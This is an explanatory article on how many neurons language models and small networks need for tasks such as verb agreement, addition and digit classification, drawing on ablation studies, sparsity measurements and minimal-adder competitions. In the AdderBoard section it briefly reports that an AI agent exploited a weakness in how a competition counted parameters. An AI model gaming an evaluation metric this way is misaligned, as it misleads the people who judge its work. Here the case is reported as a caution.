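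The circuit needs far more connections than neurons. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, ranked the connections between them and removed the weakest. They had to keep about 100,000 connections to get faithfulness above 80%. A circuit with few neurons can therefore still be too complicated for a person to follow, and they acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons to interpret easily.

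### From Dallas to Austin

The same method can trace how a model answers a question that takes two steps. Answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues studied such questions in another model, using learned features as the units. Arora and colleagues repeated the study with neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B.

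They used RelP to score each neuron's contribution to the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens, and kept those that contributed at least 0.5% of the total. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these, they picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were particularly meaningful, and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Example of what a neuron responds to |
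|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | the word "capital" in several languages |
| State | 6 | statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | the word "is" in statements about state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

The researchers tested each group separately by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For instance, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. The researchers also varied a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 similar questions. In most cases, this was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state's name.

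These experiments show that particular neurons influence particular steps, but not that either 23 or 257 neurons are sufficient. The count of 257 depends on the 0.5% threshold, and the count of 23 depends on which descriptions a person found meaningful. Multiplying an activation by −4 can also push a model into states it would never reach by itself, so a large effect does not measure how much the model normally relies on the neuron.

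Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. These neurons are always active, so studying them explains little about how the model finds state capitals, but the model may still need them. The Mixtral expert whose removal damaged almost everything shows that a unit can be essential to a task without being specific to it. Counting only task-specific neurons leaves out such units.

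### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports an even smaller group of neurons used for arithmetic. The paper studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts 14 to February, rather than counting around a circle of 12 months. When the researchers copied the internal representation of the sum from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", whatever the original question was.

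They traced the addition to the MLP in layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. To find the neurons responsible, they first searched the residual stream for a small set of directions, or subspace, that held the sum. They looked for directions in which swapping the values between two prompts would also swap the answers. For ordinary addition, they found a subspace with 16 dimensions, compared with 4,096 in the full stream.

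They then gave each neuron in layer 18 a write score, which measures how much of its output goes into that subspace:

ω = ‖Rd‖ / ‖d‖

Here d is the neuron's list of output weights, and R projects it onto the subspace. The score is 1 if the neuron's output lies entirely inside the subspace and 0 if none of it does. A random direction would score about √(16/4,096), or 0.06. Only 28 of the 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4, a threshold that Feucht and colleagues chose by eye. At the same threshold, 16 neurons qualified for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these neurons were among the 28.

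The table shows the model's accuracy (%) after three interventions on layer 18. The first sets all neurons in the layer except the 28 to zero, the second sets only those 28 to zero, and the third reverses the signs of their activations.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 on | The 28 zeroed | Signs reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
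| Weekdays, 1 to 7 days later | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Months, 1 to 12 months later | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| Months, 13 to 24 months later | 64.9 | 70.8 | 23.6 | 16.3 | 8.3 |
| Hours, 1 to 24 hours later | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 16.3 | 4.2 |

Zeroing the 28 neurons lowers the model's accuracy on addition by 70 percentage points, while zeroing the other 14,308 neurons in the layer lowers it by 8. This is strong evidence that the 28 are unusually important for addition, since a random set of 28 would consist almost entirely of neurons the model can lose together with little harm. The model still gets 24% of additions right without them, far above chance, so other neurons or layers must supply part of the answer.

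The 28 addition neurons come closer to being sufficient for some wordings than for others. With one rephrased question about weekdays, accuracy was slightly higher with only these neurons on than with the layer intact. With a question about the time of a flight, the intact model scored 39.5%. Accuracy fell to 20.3% when only the 28 were kept and to 23.0% when they were zeroed, so the rest of the layer mattered at least as much as they did for that wording.

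Each neuron in the group responds periodically to the sum, so a neuron with a period of 10 responds in much the same way to 4, 14 and 24. Feucht and colleagues found separate clusters of neurons with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. We can picture each period as a clock face with that many positions and a hand that marks the sum. For 18 + 4 = 22, the hand points to 0 on the clock with two positions and to 2 on the clocks with five, ten and twenty. The outputs of several neurons add up to form each hand, which points in roughly the right direction.

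A single clock with 100 positions would in principle be enough for sums up to 100, but neighbouring sums would be only 3.6 degrees apart. The clock with two positions puts them on opposite sides. That clock uses two neurons, one for odd sums and one for even sums. When the researchers zeroed just these two, the model gave more probability to answers next to the correct one. The clusters therefore carry overlapping information, but losing one still makes the answer less precise.

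The group of 28 is probably incomplete even within layer 18. With only those neurons on, most of the additional errors occurred when both numbers were large, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that the threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

A bigger limitation is that they ablated neurons in only one layer, leaving the other 31 MLP layers, with 444,416 neurons, and all the attention heads running. Earlier layers have to recognise the numbers and bring them to the last token, and later ones have to turn the sum into a word. In the instruction-tuned Llama, Arora and colleagues found neurons that track the last digit of a sum in layer 21 and its tens digit in layer 28. The 28 neurons in layer 18 therefore account for most of one step in addition, and the whole task uses more neurons.

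### Tasks that may not fit into a few neurons

Verb agreement and addition may be unusually favourable cases, because the features they depend on line up with neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined how often features line up with neurons. A transcoder is a learned substitute for an MLP layer that uses a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Its features can be any directions, so they don't have to match the original neurons.

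In 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, some features closely matched a single neuron in both input and output. In the late layers of Gemma 3, these features accounted for 58% of feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. In the early layers of the 4-billion-parameter version, the share was close to zero. Individual neurons are therefore a more natural unit in late layers than in early ones, and a task that relies on early layers may need many more neurons.

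The number of neurons a task involves also depends on the kind of information it uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to specific two-word phrases, using 1,500 phrases from web text. For about three quarters of the phrases, the transcoder feature they selected responded most strongly to the phrase itself. For neurons, the proportion was close to zero. A behaviour triggered by one such phrase could depend on a single transcoder feature and still involve many neurons.

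They also ran models on only the most active neurons in each layer. In Gemma 3 4B, this changed the predictions a great deal until they trained a linear map to correct each layer's reduced output. With the correction, the predictions were closer to the original model's than they were with transcoders. As with the refitted readout in the XOR network, the small set worked well only after the experimenters adjusted the computation that followed it.

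Researchers also debate whether individual neurons have clear meanings. In an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. He calls the audit preliminary and a technical paper is still to come, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study of self-repair with Rushing, objected that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose.

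Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't measure how many neurons a task needs. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron in an image model that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. He interprets it as a detector of pointed shapes, because it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables. The neuron may have one clear function, but the model would need other neurons to distinguish a fox from a car.

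## How many of a language model's predictions rest on small neuron groups

Researchers chose to study verb agreement and addition in advance, so they may have picked tasks that happen to need few neurons. Arora and colleagues, for instance, started from a benchmark of sentences with singular and plural subjects. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) started from ordinary text instead. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for small groups of neurons that recur across millions of prompts, then measured how many predictions depend on such groups. By their most lenient definition, about one in ten predictions did.

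### Finding groups without choosing a task

Shilov and colleagues used ten million prompts, half from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical web pages. They added about 470,000 prompts aimed at behaviours likely to depend on few neurons, such as writing code and answering quiz questions. They measured only at the last token of each prompt, where the model predicts the next token.

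For each prompt, they scored every MLP neuron by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the log probability of the model's top-ranked next token. Like the gradient scores described earlier, this estimates the effect of zeroing the neuron. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 per prompt. They left out the last two layers because influence there seemed to be spread over more neurons, even on single prompts.

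To check the scores, they ran arithmetic prompts and looked at the top 40 neurons in layer 18. These included 17 of the 28 addition neurons and 14 of the 15 weekday neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found by a different method.

Shilov and colleagues then connected pairs of neurons that appeared in the same prompts' lists more often than chance would predict. They kept a connection if the pair appeared together at least five times and the count was at least 8 standard deviations above the number expected by chance. For example, two unrelated neurons that each make the list on 1% of ten million prompts would appear together on about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. A pair that appears together on 1,300 prompts is about 9.5 standard deviations above that, so its connection would be kept.

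The Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in networks, then divided the neurons into closely connected groups. Raising the algorithm's resolution setting makes the groups smaller. No single resolution suited every behaviour, so the researchers used six and pooled the results. They removed 17 "always on" neurons, which had appeared on the list for more than 20% of prompts, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

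### Three causal tests

Neurons that often appear together do not necessarily act together, so Shilov and colleagues tested the groups by zero ablation on new prompts. They drew another ten million prompts from the same sources and had about 8.9 million left after removing duplicates. For each test, they chose some of the layers containing the group's neurons, zeroed neurons in those layers at the last token, and measured the KL divergence between the original and new next-token probabilities.

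| Test | Neurons zeroed in the chosen layers | KL needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Group necessity | only the group | at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | all except the group and the always-on neurons | at most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | all except the always-on neurons | at least 0.7 |

Without the layer test, a group would look sufficient in any layers that the prediction did not need. For a group with neurons in layers 2, 5 and 8, the researchers could test layer 5 alone or layers 5 and 8 together. A prompt counted as explained if one group passed all three tests in the same layers.

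To illustrate the thresholds, suppose the model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%. If an ablation changes these to 63% and 37%, the KL is 0.19, just low enough for sufficiency. If the first word falls to 33%, the KL reaches 0.71. A group can therefore pass the sufficiency test even when the prediction becomes noticeably less confident. In one respect, though, the test is stricter than the one for verb agreement, because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens instead of two forms of a verb.

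### Coverage

| Largest group allowed | Layers that one group must explain | Held-out prompts explained |
|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons | at least 1 | 10.3% |
| 128 neurons | at least 4 | 8.7% |
| 128 neurons | at least 12 | 3.3% |
| 16 neurons | at least 1 | 6.7% |
| 16 neurons | at least 8 | 2.5% |

The size limit applies to the whole group across all layers. Twelve layers of Llama contain 172,032 MLP neurons, so on 3.3% of prompts the researchers could zero almost all of them at the last token with little effect on the prediction.

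At the best single resolution, all the groups together covered 5.7% of prompts, and ten of them accounted for about a quarter of that (1.5% of prompts). Pooling all six resolutions raised coverage to 10.3%, but using 14 resolutions raised it only to 10.4%. Coverage was nearly the same on the prompts used to find the groups (10.2%), so the groups do not just fit peculiarities of those prompts.

Shilov and colleagues compare their result with a random baseline of 3%. To build this baseline, they took the groups that had explained at least one prompt and shuffled neurons between them within each layer, rather than sampling from all the model's neurons. Each shuffled group therefore had the same size and layers as a real one, and consisted of neurons from groups that had already passed the tests. In this comparison, which they ran separately on one million prompts, the shuffled groups covered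 2.91% of prompts and the real ones 9.94%.

The gap is good evidence that the neurons in the real groups belong together. But subtracting 3 from 10 to get 7% would undercount the predictions that depend on few neurons, because a shuffled group that passes the tests is still a small set of neurons that is necessary and sufficient in the chosen layers. A shuffled group could pass, for example, if one neuron has most of the effect and the others hardly matter.

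Some of the extra prompts aimed at likely behaviours were also in the main evaluation, which could have inflated the coverage. Coverage still reached almost 10% in the smaller run, where it was measured on only the three ordinary sources.

In the same run, the researchers tried other ways of picking the top five neurons in each layer. Choosing them by activation alone, without the gradient, reduced coverage to between 2.5% and 2.7%, slightly below that of the shuffled groups. High activation is evidently a poor guide to which neurons a prediction depends on, as Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues had found in a much smaller network.

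### Which behaviours the groups support

Shilov and colleagues used a language model, gpt-5.6-terra, to classify the 5,281 groups that explained at least ten prompts at one resolution. For each group, they gave it up to 100 prompts, with the studied model's predictions before and after the ablation. They warn that some labels may be wrong or too broad.

| What the groups do | Share of explained prompts | Share of groups |
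|---|---|---|
| Complete common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Hold down the probability of a particular word | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Control formatting and layout | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Apply grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Finish words split into several tokens | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Promote the vocabulary of a topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieve or compute an answer | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Most of these behaviours are simple and local. One group promotes "each" only where it would begin "each other". Another group, two neurons in layer 29, lowers the probability of "fraction" and "fractions". Zeroing them after "we could conceivably give" raises the probability of "fractions" from 21% to 74%.

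Grammar accounts for a small share of the groups but a much larger share of the prompts, because a rule such as singular and plural agreement applies to so much text. A researcher who uses agreement as a test case is therefore studying a behaviour that comes up in text more often than most behaviours with small groups.

Retrieval and computation are much rarer, accounting for 2.9% of the explained prompts. The groups at this resolution explained less than 6% of all prompts, so small groups for recalling facts, copying names and doing arithmetic explained fewer than one prompt in 500, although a quarter of the text came from mathematical pages. One group in this class has 42 neurons for multiplication and division. When the researchers zeroed them, the model completed "799 = 17 x" with 43 instead of 47.

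Shilov and colleagues speculate that training dedicates neurons to computations that are frequent and need precise answers, such as closing a bracket. They did not test this, and they note that their method also finds frequent behaviours more easily.

### Six neurons for "an"

The group they studied most closely promotes words that start with a vowel after the article "an". It has six neurons, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. To see how reliably the model depends on these neurons, the researchers sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed its tests on those prompts.

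Zeroing the six neurons gave a median KL of 4.99, whereas zeroing six random neurons barely changed most predictions. When the researchers instead kept those six neurons plus four always-on neurons and zeroed the other 86,006 in those layers, the median KL was only 0.053. Zeroing the six had little effect on a small share of prompts, including fixed phrases such as "to give you an", where the next word is probably "example" for other reasons.

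When the researchers zeroed everything except the four always-on neurons, the median KL was 3.15, lower than when they zeroed only the six. This may be because, without these six neurons, the rest of those layers makes words that do not fit "an" more likely, so zeroing the rest as well partly offsets the effect.

They also tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group had passed. The other neurons in the six layers, except the always-on ones, stayed at zero. Each of the six neurons is in a different layer, so the table labels them by layer.

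| Neurons left on | Mean KL |
|---|---|
| all six | 0.06 |
| any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| none | 4.56 |

Removing any one neuron alone makes little difference. Removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 raises the KL divergence to 0.65, and also removing the one in layer 12 raises it to 2.20. The neuron in layer 14 is the most effective by itself, but the network doesn't need it if the others are on.

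With a KL threshold of 0.2, the smallest sufficient set has two neurons, since the best single neuron leaves a KL of 0.68. The neurons in layers 5 and 14 form such a set. A discovered group can therefore contain several times as many neurons as are needed for the behaviour, which is the same problem as with the copies in the XOR network.

Shilov and colleagues call this pattern redundant voting, meaning that the neurons contribute unequally but can partly replace one another. Simple addition could produce a similar pattern, without any neuron that becomes active only when another fails. Suppose words starting with a vowel begin 4 logits behind the alternatives, and each of six neurons adds 2 to their score. With all six neurons on, these words lead by 8 and get a combined probability of 99.97%. With five on, they lead by 6 and get 99.8%. With two on, they tie with the alternatives and get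 50%, and with none on they get 2%. Every neuron adds the same amount, but removing the first one barely matters because the probability is already close to its maximum. The real neurons contribute less equally, and the researchers did not test whether the neurons' effects add up.

A group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, which copies names from earlier in the prompt, behaves very differently. In one prompt about a malicious file called "Delta.exe", the model was almost certain of "Delta", but zeroing the group made it predict "location". Removing one of the seven, a neuron in layer 23, raised the mean KL from 0.05 to 7.37. If the model were certain of the right name, a KL of 7.37 would mean the name's probability had fallen to about 0.06%.

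Removing neurons one at a time would miss the "an" group but could find this neuron. However, the researchers removed it while the other MLP neurons in those layers were also off, and some of those neurons might have compensated in the intact model.

### Why the true share could be higher

This method found a small group of neurons for 10.3% of predictions. Shilov and colleagues do not present that figure as an upper limit, and several features of the method make it likely to miss groups.

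A behaviour may be too rare in the data for its neurons to appear together often enough, or its neurons may have low gradient scores. The Leiden algorithm also puts every neuron into only one group at each resolution. If a neuron contributes to both plural nouns and plural verbs, the algorithm has to separate it from some of the neurons it works with.

The necessity test also excludes small groups that duplicate each other. If either of two groups can produce the prediction alone, as with the two heads of the OR gate, neither is necessary, so both fail the test. The more redundant a behaviour is, the less likely this method is to count it, even if five neurons are sufficient.

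A prompt can also fail because zeroing nearly all the MLP neurons in the tested layers does not change the prediction much. This does not show whether the prediction depends on few or many neurons elsewhere in the model. The other 89.7% of prompts are therefore a mixture of predictions that need many neurons, predictions whose small groups the method missed, and predictions that did not depend strongly enough on the tested layers. The experiment cannot determine how large each part is.

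### What else was running

The sufficiency test leaves much of the model running, so 10.3% is not the share of predictions that the model could make with 128 neurons alone. When a group explains one layer, the other 31 MLP layers and all the attention heads stay intact. A group that explains 12 layers still leaves 20 MLP layers intact. The always-on neurons also stay on during the test, although the counts exclude them.

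The researchers turned off neurons only at the last token. In "2+5=", neurons at the earlier tokens may help to represent the 2 and the 5 before attention heads bring that information to the last token. A small group at the last token could therefore be finishing a computation that involved many more neurons earlier in the prompt.

### Neurons per prediction and neurons overall

Even if each prediction depended on only a few neurons, the model as a whole might use nearly all of them, because different predictions can depend on different neurons. For example, a layer of 10,000 neurons could use 100 for each prediction and still use every neuron across many predictions. The thousands of groups that Shilov and colleagues found partly illustrate this.

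The two counts are easy to compare in models with ReLU, because many of their activations are exactly zero. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons in each MLP layer. On average, 911 neurons per layer (16%) were active on a token. When they added a mild penalty on activations during training, the average fell to 29 (0.5%). Mean accuracy on seven reasoning and knowledge tasks was 46.4% without the penalty and 46.2% with it.

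More than 30% of the neurons in the penalised model became permanently inactive. That leaves up to about 3,900 neurons per layer that are active at least sometimes, more than 130 times the average of 29 active for a single token. A network that kept only the 29 neurons active for one token would fail on most other text.

The number also varied between tokens, and the highest count in a layer was often more than ten times that layer's average. Tokens that make the next one easy to predict, such as "doesn" and parts of common web addresses, activated the fewest neurons, while informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most. The first few tokens of a passage also activated far more neurons than later ones, perhaps because the model has no earlier context to use.

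Larger models can be sparse without a penalty. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that about 93% of activations are zero in the MLP layers of Nemotron-H-8B, which squares the output of its ReLU. The average was at least 91.8% in each of 256 batches of text. In a small model with the same activation function, the share of zeros rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82%.

Counting zeros does not show how many neurons a prediction uses in Llama or most other current models, because their activation functions almost never output exactly zero. When Cetin and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model with SiLU instead of ReLU, all 5,632 neurons per layer were active on every token, and mean accuracy was 47.1%. Many of those activations may be too small to matter, so the count does not show that this model needs six times as many neurons as the unpenalised ReLU version.

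In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured the largest fraction of activations they could zero while a language model kept at least 99% of its average accuracy on nine tasks. For each token and layer, they kept just enough of the largest activations to make up a chosen share of the total magnitude, and zeroed the rest. With activations of 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and a share of 80%, they would keep only the first two.

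| Model | Activations zeroed, pretrained version | Activations zeroed, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66% | 69% |

Larger models generally tolerated more zeros, though the Qwen models did not follow a steady trend. The fraction of zeros tolerated also depended on the task. In LLaDA-8B, which produces a whole passage at once and refines it repeatedly, this fraction ranged from 51% on a pronoun resolution test to 83% on a test of everyday physical reasoning.

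In the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing 52% of activations leaves about 6,900 neurons per layer active for each token, or about 220,000 in the whole model. That is over a thousand times the 200 or so neurons in the circuit for verb agreement. The numbers are compatible because the experiments tested very different things. Szatkowski and colleagues zeroed activations in every layer and at every token, so the remaining neurons had to support everything the model does in nine tasks. The agreement circuit only had to reproduce the choice between two verb forms.

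Szatkowski and colleagues also select neurons by the size of their activations rather than by their effect on the answer. They describe their figures as a lower bound on how many activations a model can lose. A better selection method might show that Llama needs far fewer than 6,900 neurons per layer for a token.

The neurons that stay on also change as a model works. On a programming test, LLaDA could lose about 80% of its activations at each refinement step, and this fraction stayed fairly stable. But the overlap with the neurons kept at the first step fell quickly, so the model used more neurons over the whole process than at any one step.

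Neurons may be the wrong unit for this comparison if a mechanism spans many neurons. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction from a layer's input and writes one direction to its output. They found that only a small fraction of these pieces was needed for any one input, so this model too appears to use few parts at a time.

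Braun and colleagues apply a stricter standard for deciding that a piece is not needed. They require that the unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination, and they search for the combination that does the most damage. If all the supposedly unneeded pieces were only removed together, two pieces that cancel each other would wrongly count as unneeded.

Most sufficiency tests on neurons use the weaker standard. Shilov and colleagues showed that the model could still predict "an" with 86,006 other neurons in six layers removed at once. They did not show that it could do so whichever half of those neurons was removed. Removing only half could change the prediction if some of the neurons normally cancel each other.

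## Training networks of different sizes to find the fewest units a task needs

Ablation cannot show whether a smaller network could have performed the same task, so researchers also build or train networks of different sizes. Three different numbers could count as the minimum:

- The expressible minimum is the size of the smallest network that can perform the task with any weights at all.
- The trainable minimum is the size of the smallest network that reliably learns the task from random starting weights.
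- The smallest sufficient subset is the size of the smallest sufficient set of units in a larger trained network.

The expressible minimum can't be larger than the trainable minimum or the smallest sufficient subset. A network trained to do the task can express it, and so can a sufficient subset left after ablating a larger network. The trainable minimum may be larger or smaller than the smallest sufficient subset.

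In the XOR example, the expressible minimum is two hidden neurons, while the smallest sufficient subset of the ten-neuron network has five under zero ablation. The trainable minimum would depend on the training algorithm, the starting weights and how often training must succeed to count as reliable.

### What a given number of neurons can express

Theorems about minimum width usually concern networks that must be able to approximate any continuous function. *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (2025) cites a proof that such a network must be at least as wide as its number of inputs or outputs, whichever is larger. A narrower layer would discard information that some functions need. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, this means at least 784 neurons per layer. But a network that only has to recognise digits can discard most of the detail in an image, so it can be much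 narrower.

Some networks cannot perform certain tasks at any width. For example, if every hidden neuron squares its weighted sum, a network with one hidden layer can only compute polynomials of degree at most two, so it cannot compute x³ exactly. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) proves that, for networks with a similar restriction, training error on tasks outside a limited family stays above a certain level however many hidden neurons are added.

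*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* gives a lower bound on the number of neurons a network needs to compute many features at once. One of its examples is rearranging a list of yes-or-no features into a specified order. With 1,000 features there are 1,000! possible orders, so the weights need about 8,530 bits to specify one of them. If n neurons have n × n weights of 8 bits each, n must be at least 33. The same calculation for a million features gives about 1,520 neurons.

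In general, the number of neurons must grow at least as fast as √(m log m), where m is the number of computed features. The paper also constructs networks that come close to this bound when only a few features are active at a time. Merely representing the features takes far fewer neurons, and their number can grow as slowly as log m. The bound applies to a network design that must be able to put a list in any order. Some orders, such as leaving the list unchanged, are much easier to specify.

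*Compressed Computation* (2025) infers from this work that models probably face strong pressure to compute with as few neurons as possible. This is plausible when neurons are scarce, but the wide-network experiments described below show that training often leaves many spare neurons.

### The smallest transformers that can add

Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs AdderBoard, a public competition to build the smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers. An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 unseen additions right. Some entrants set the weights by hand, which shows that a transformer of that size can express addition. Others train them with a general-purpose algorithm, which shows that a transformer of that size can also learn it.

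The competition counts parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, instead of neurons. A number that the model uses in several places counts once, and fixed codes for the digits' positions do not count. In April 2026, the smallest trained model on the leaderboard had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-coded one had 10. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a trained model with 57. That model represents the ten digits as evenly spaced points on an arc, so three parameters replace a table of twenty numbers.

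| Model | Weights | Parameters | Width of residual stream | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's first attempt | trained | 6,080 | 16 | 48 in each of two layers |
| yinglunz's smallest entry | trained | 456 | 7 | 14 |
| tbukic's smallest entry | trained | 62 | 3 | 2 |
| Zarechnev's model | trained | 57 | 5 | 2 |
| lokimorty's smallest entry | hand-coded | 10 | 2 | 2 |

The smallest models trained to add have about six times as many parameters as the smallest hand-coded one, but the same number of MLP neurons. So whether a network must be larger to learn addition than to express it depends on whether we measure size in parameters or neurons.

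Two ReLU neurons are enough to detect a carry. If s is the sum of the digits in a column, ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10) is 0 when s is 9 or less and 1 when s is 10 or more. The output of a single ReLU would keep growing as s increases. When Zarechnev trained a version with one MLP neuron, it predicted only 60% of tokens correctly, and he concluded that detecting carries requires two.

That conclusion may apply only to his architecture. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an even smaller adder, with five parameters, that an AI agent designed in eight minutes. The adder uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends, so one sigmoid can replace two ReLUs. It passed all 10,010 of the competition's tests. But in its next session, the agent exploited a weakness in how parameters were counted, so very small counts need careful checking.

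The trainable minimum has also fallen as methods improved. Two coding agents produced the first models, with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Several researchers then saw accuracy drop sharply below about 800 parameters, but later entrants succeeded with less than a tenth as many parameters.

Zarechnev's biggest improvement came from training on more additions in which a carry passes through many columns. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits add up to 9, which happens in one random column out of ten. Additions like 9,999,999,999 + 1, where the carry passes through nine columns, are extremely rare in random data. Only about one in ten random starting points led to a working model with 75 parameters and relatively few examples of long carries, while all three starting points tried with 74 parameters and many more such examples did.

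Three runs is a small sample, and Zarechnev lists only one starting point known to work for the 57-parameter model. Training can therefore find a solution at that size, but may not do so reliably.

A failed attempt also doesn't rule out a smaller model. Zarechnev's attempt to share one set of normalisation weights between three parts of the network failed in a 170-parameter model, but the same sharing worked in the smaller ones. In March 2026 he estimated that learning addition took 1.43 times as many parameters as expressing it, based on hand-coded models with 36 to 40 parameters. The ratio rises to 5.7 if the 10-parameter model is used as the baseline instead.

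### Why training may need more neurons than the solution does

Extra neurons can help during training even if the finished network does not need them. Suppose we train a network with two hidden ReLU neurons on XOR. If a neuron's starting weights make its weighted sum negative for all four inputs, its output and slope are both 0, so gradient descent cannot change its incoming weights. The other neuron cannot compute XOR alone, so training fails.

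If each neuron has a one in five chance of starting unusable, both neurons are usable in only 64% of two-neuron networks. In a ten-neuron network, at least two are usable more than 99.999% of the time. The real odds are worse because a usable neuron may still learn nothing helpful, but the advantage of extra neurons is similar.

This idea helps to explain why researchers train a large network and then prune it, which means removing parts of it, instead of training a small network from the start, even when few of the large network's weights are needed. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) cites several earlier studies that removed the smallest weights and often reduced the number of parameters by a factor of ten or more.

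One possible answer is Frankle and Carbin's 2019 lottery ticket hypothesis. As Casper and colleagues summarise it, the crucial computations in certain networks take place in a sparse subnetwork whose starting weights happened to suit the task. A wide network contains more potential subnetworks than a small network that starts with new random weights, so it is more likely to include a "winning ticket". These subnetworks are sets of connections, however, so one with few weights might still include many neurons.

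A small network can also fail because the training objective leads to the wrong solution. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) shows that for some kinds of data, accurate small networks exist but do not have the lowest training error. A small network can fit the outliers in its training data only by doing worse on other data, so even an algorithm that always found the lowest training error would then miss the accurate network.

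Small networks also have less room for neurons that duplicate one another. Kovalenko, Kordík and Friedjungová (2021), in *Dynamic Neural Diversification*, trained networks with 16 to 256 hidden neurons to classify pictures of clothing. They found that training stalled when the neurons' weights became similar. Penalizing similarity raised average test accuracy over the first ten passes through the data from 62.5% to 65.0% with 64 neurons, but only from 72.1% to 72.8% with 256. The penalty mainly sped up early training and generally did not improve final accuracy.

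*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) treats width as a partial substitute for training time and gradient accuracy. A wider network may reach a solution in fewer steps or with less accurate gradients, even if the learned solution is compact. The size of the smallest network that can be trained to do a task therefore also depends on how much computation is available for training.

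### Digit classifiers with 5 to 200 hidden neurons

Dixit and colleagues compared networks of different widths on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Each network had a single hidden layer with between 5 and 200 neurons. They trained ten networks for each combination of width and regularisation, which was one of three types:

- L1 regularisation adds a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the weights and pushes many of them close to zero.
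- L2 regularisation adds a penalty proportional to the squares of the weights, which mainly discourages large ones.
- No regularisation means that training only tries to reduce the classification error.

They then used zero ablation to calculate each hidden neuron's Shapley value, both for overall accuracy and for accuracy on each digit.

Every configuration reached more than 90% accuracy, even with five neurons, so the minimum needed for 90% accuracy on this task is at most five. Dixit and colleagues describe around 50 neurons as just sufficient for optimal performance.

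In the 200-neuron networks, one experiment removed the 40 neurons with the highest contributions, which tests whether those 40 are necessary as a set. A second experiment removed the other 160, which tests whether the 40 are sufficient.

| Regularisation | Accuracy without the top 40 | Effect of removing the other 160 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | chance level | none |
| L2 | chance level, with a slightly weaker effect than for L1 | none |
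| None | 50% | slight decrease |

Chance accuracy with ten digits is about 10%, so the 160 lower-ranked neurons in the unregularised network could still do part of the task, while those in the regularised networks could do almost none of it. The top 40 neurons were nearly sufficient in the unregularised network too, even though its computation was more distributed.

On this task, the smallest sufficient subset of a large network has at most 40 neurons. Among networks that were small when trained, the best-performing ones needed slightly more, about 50.

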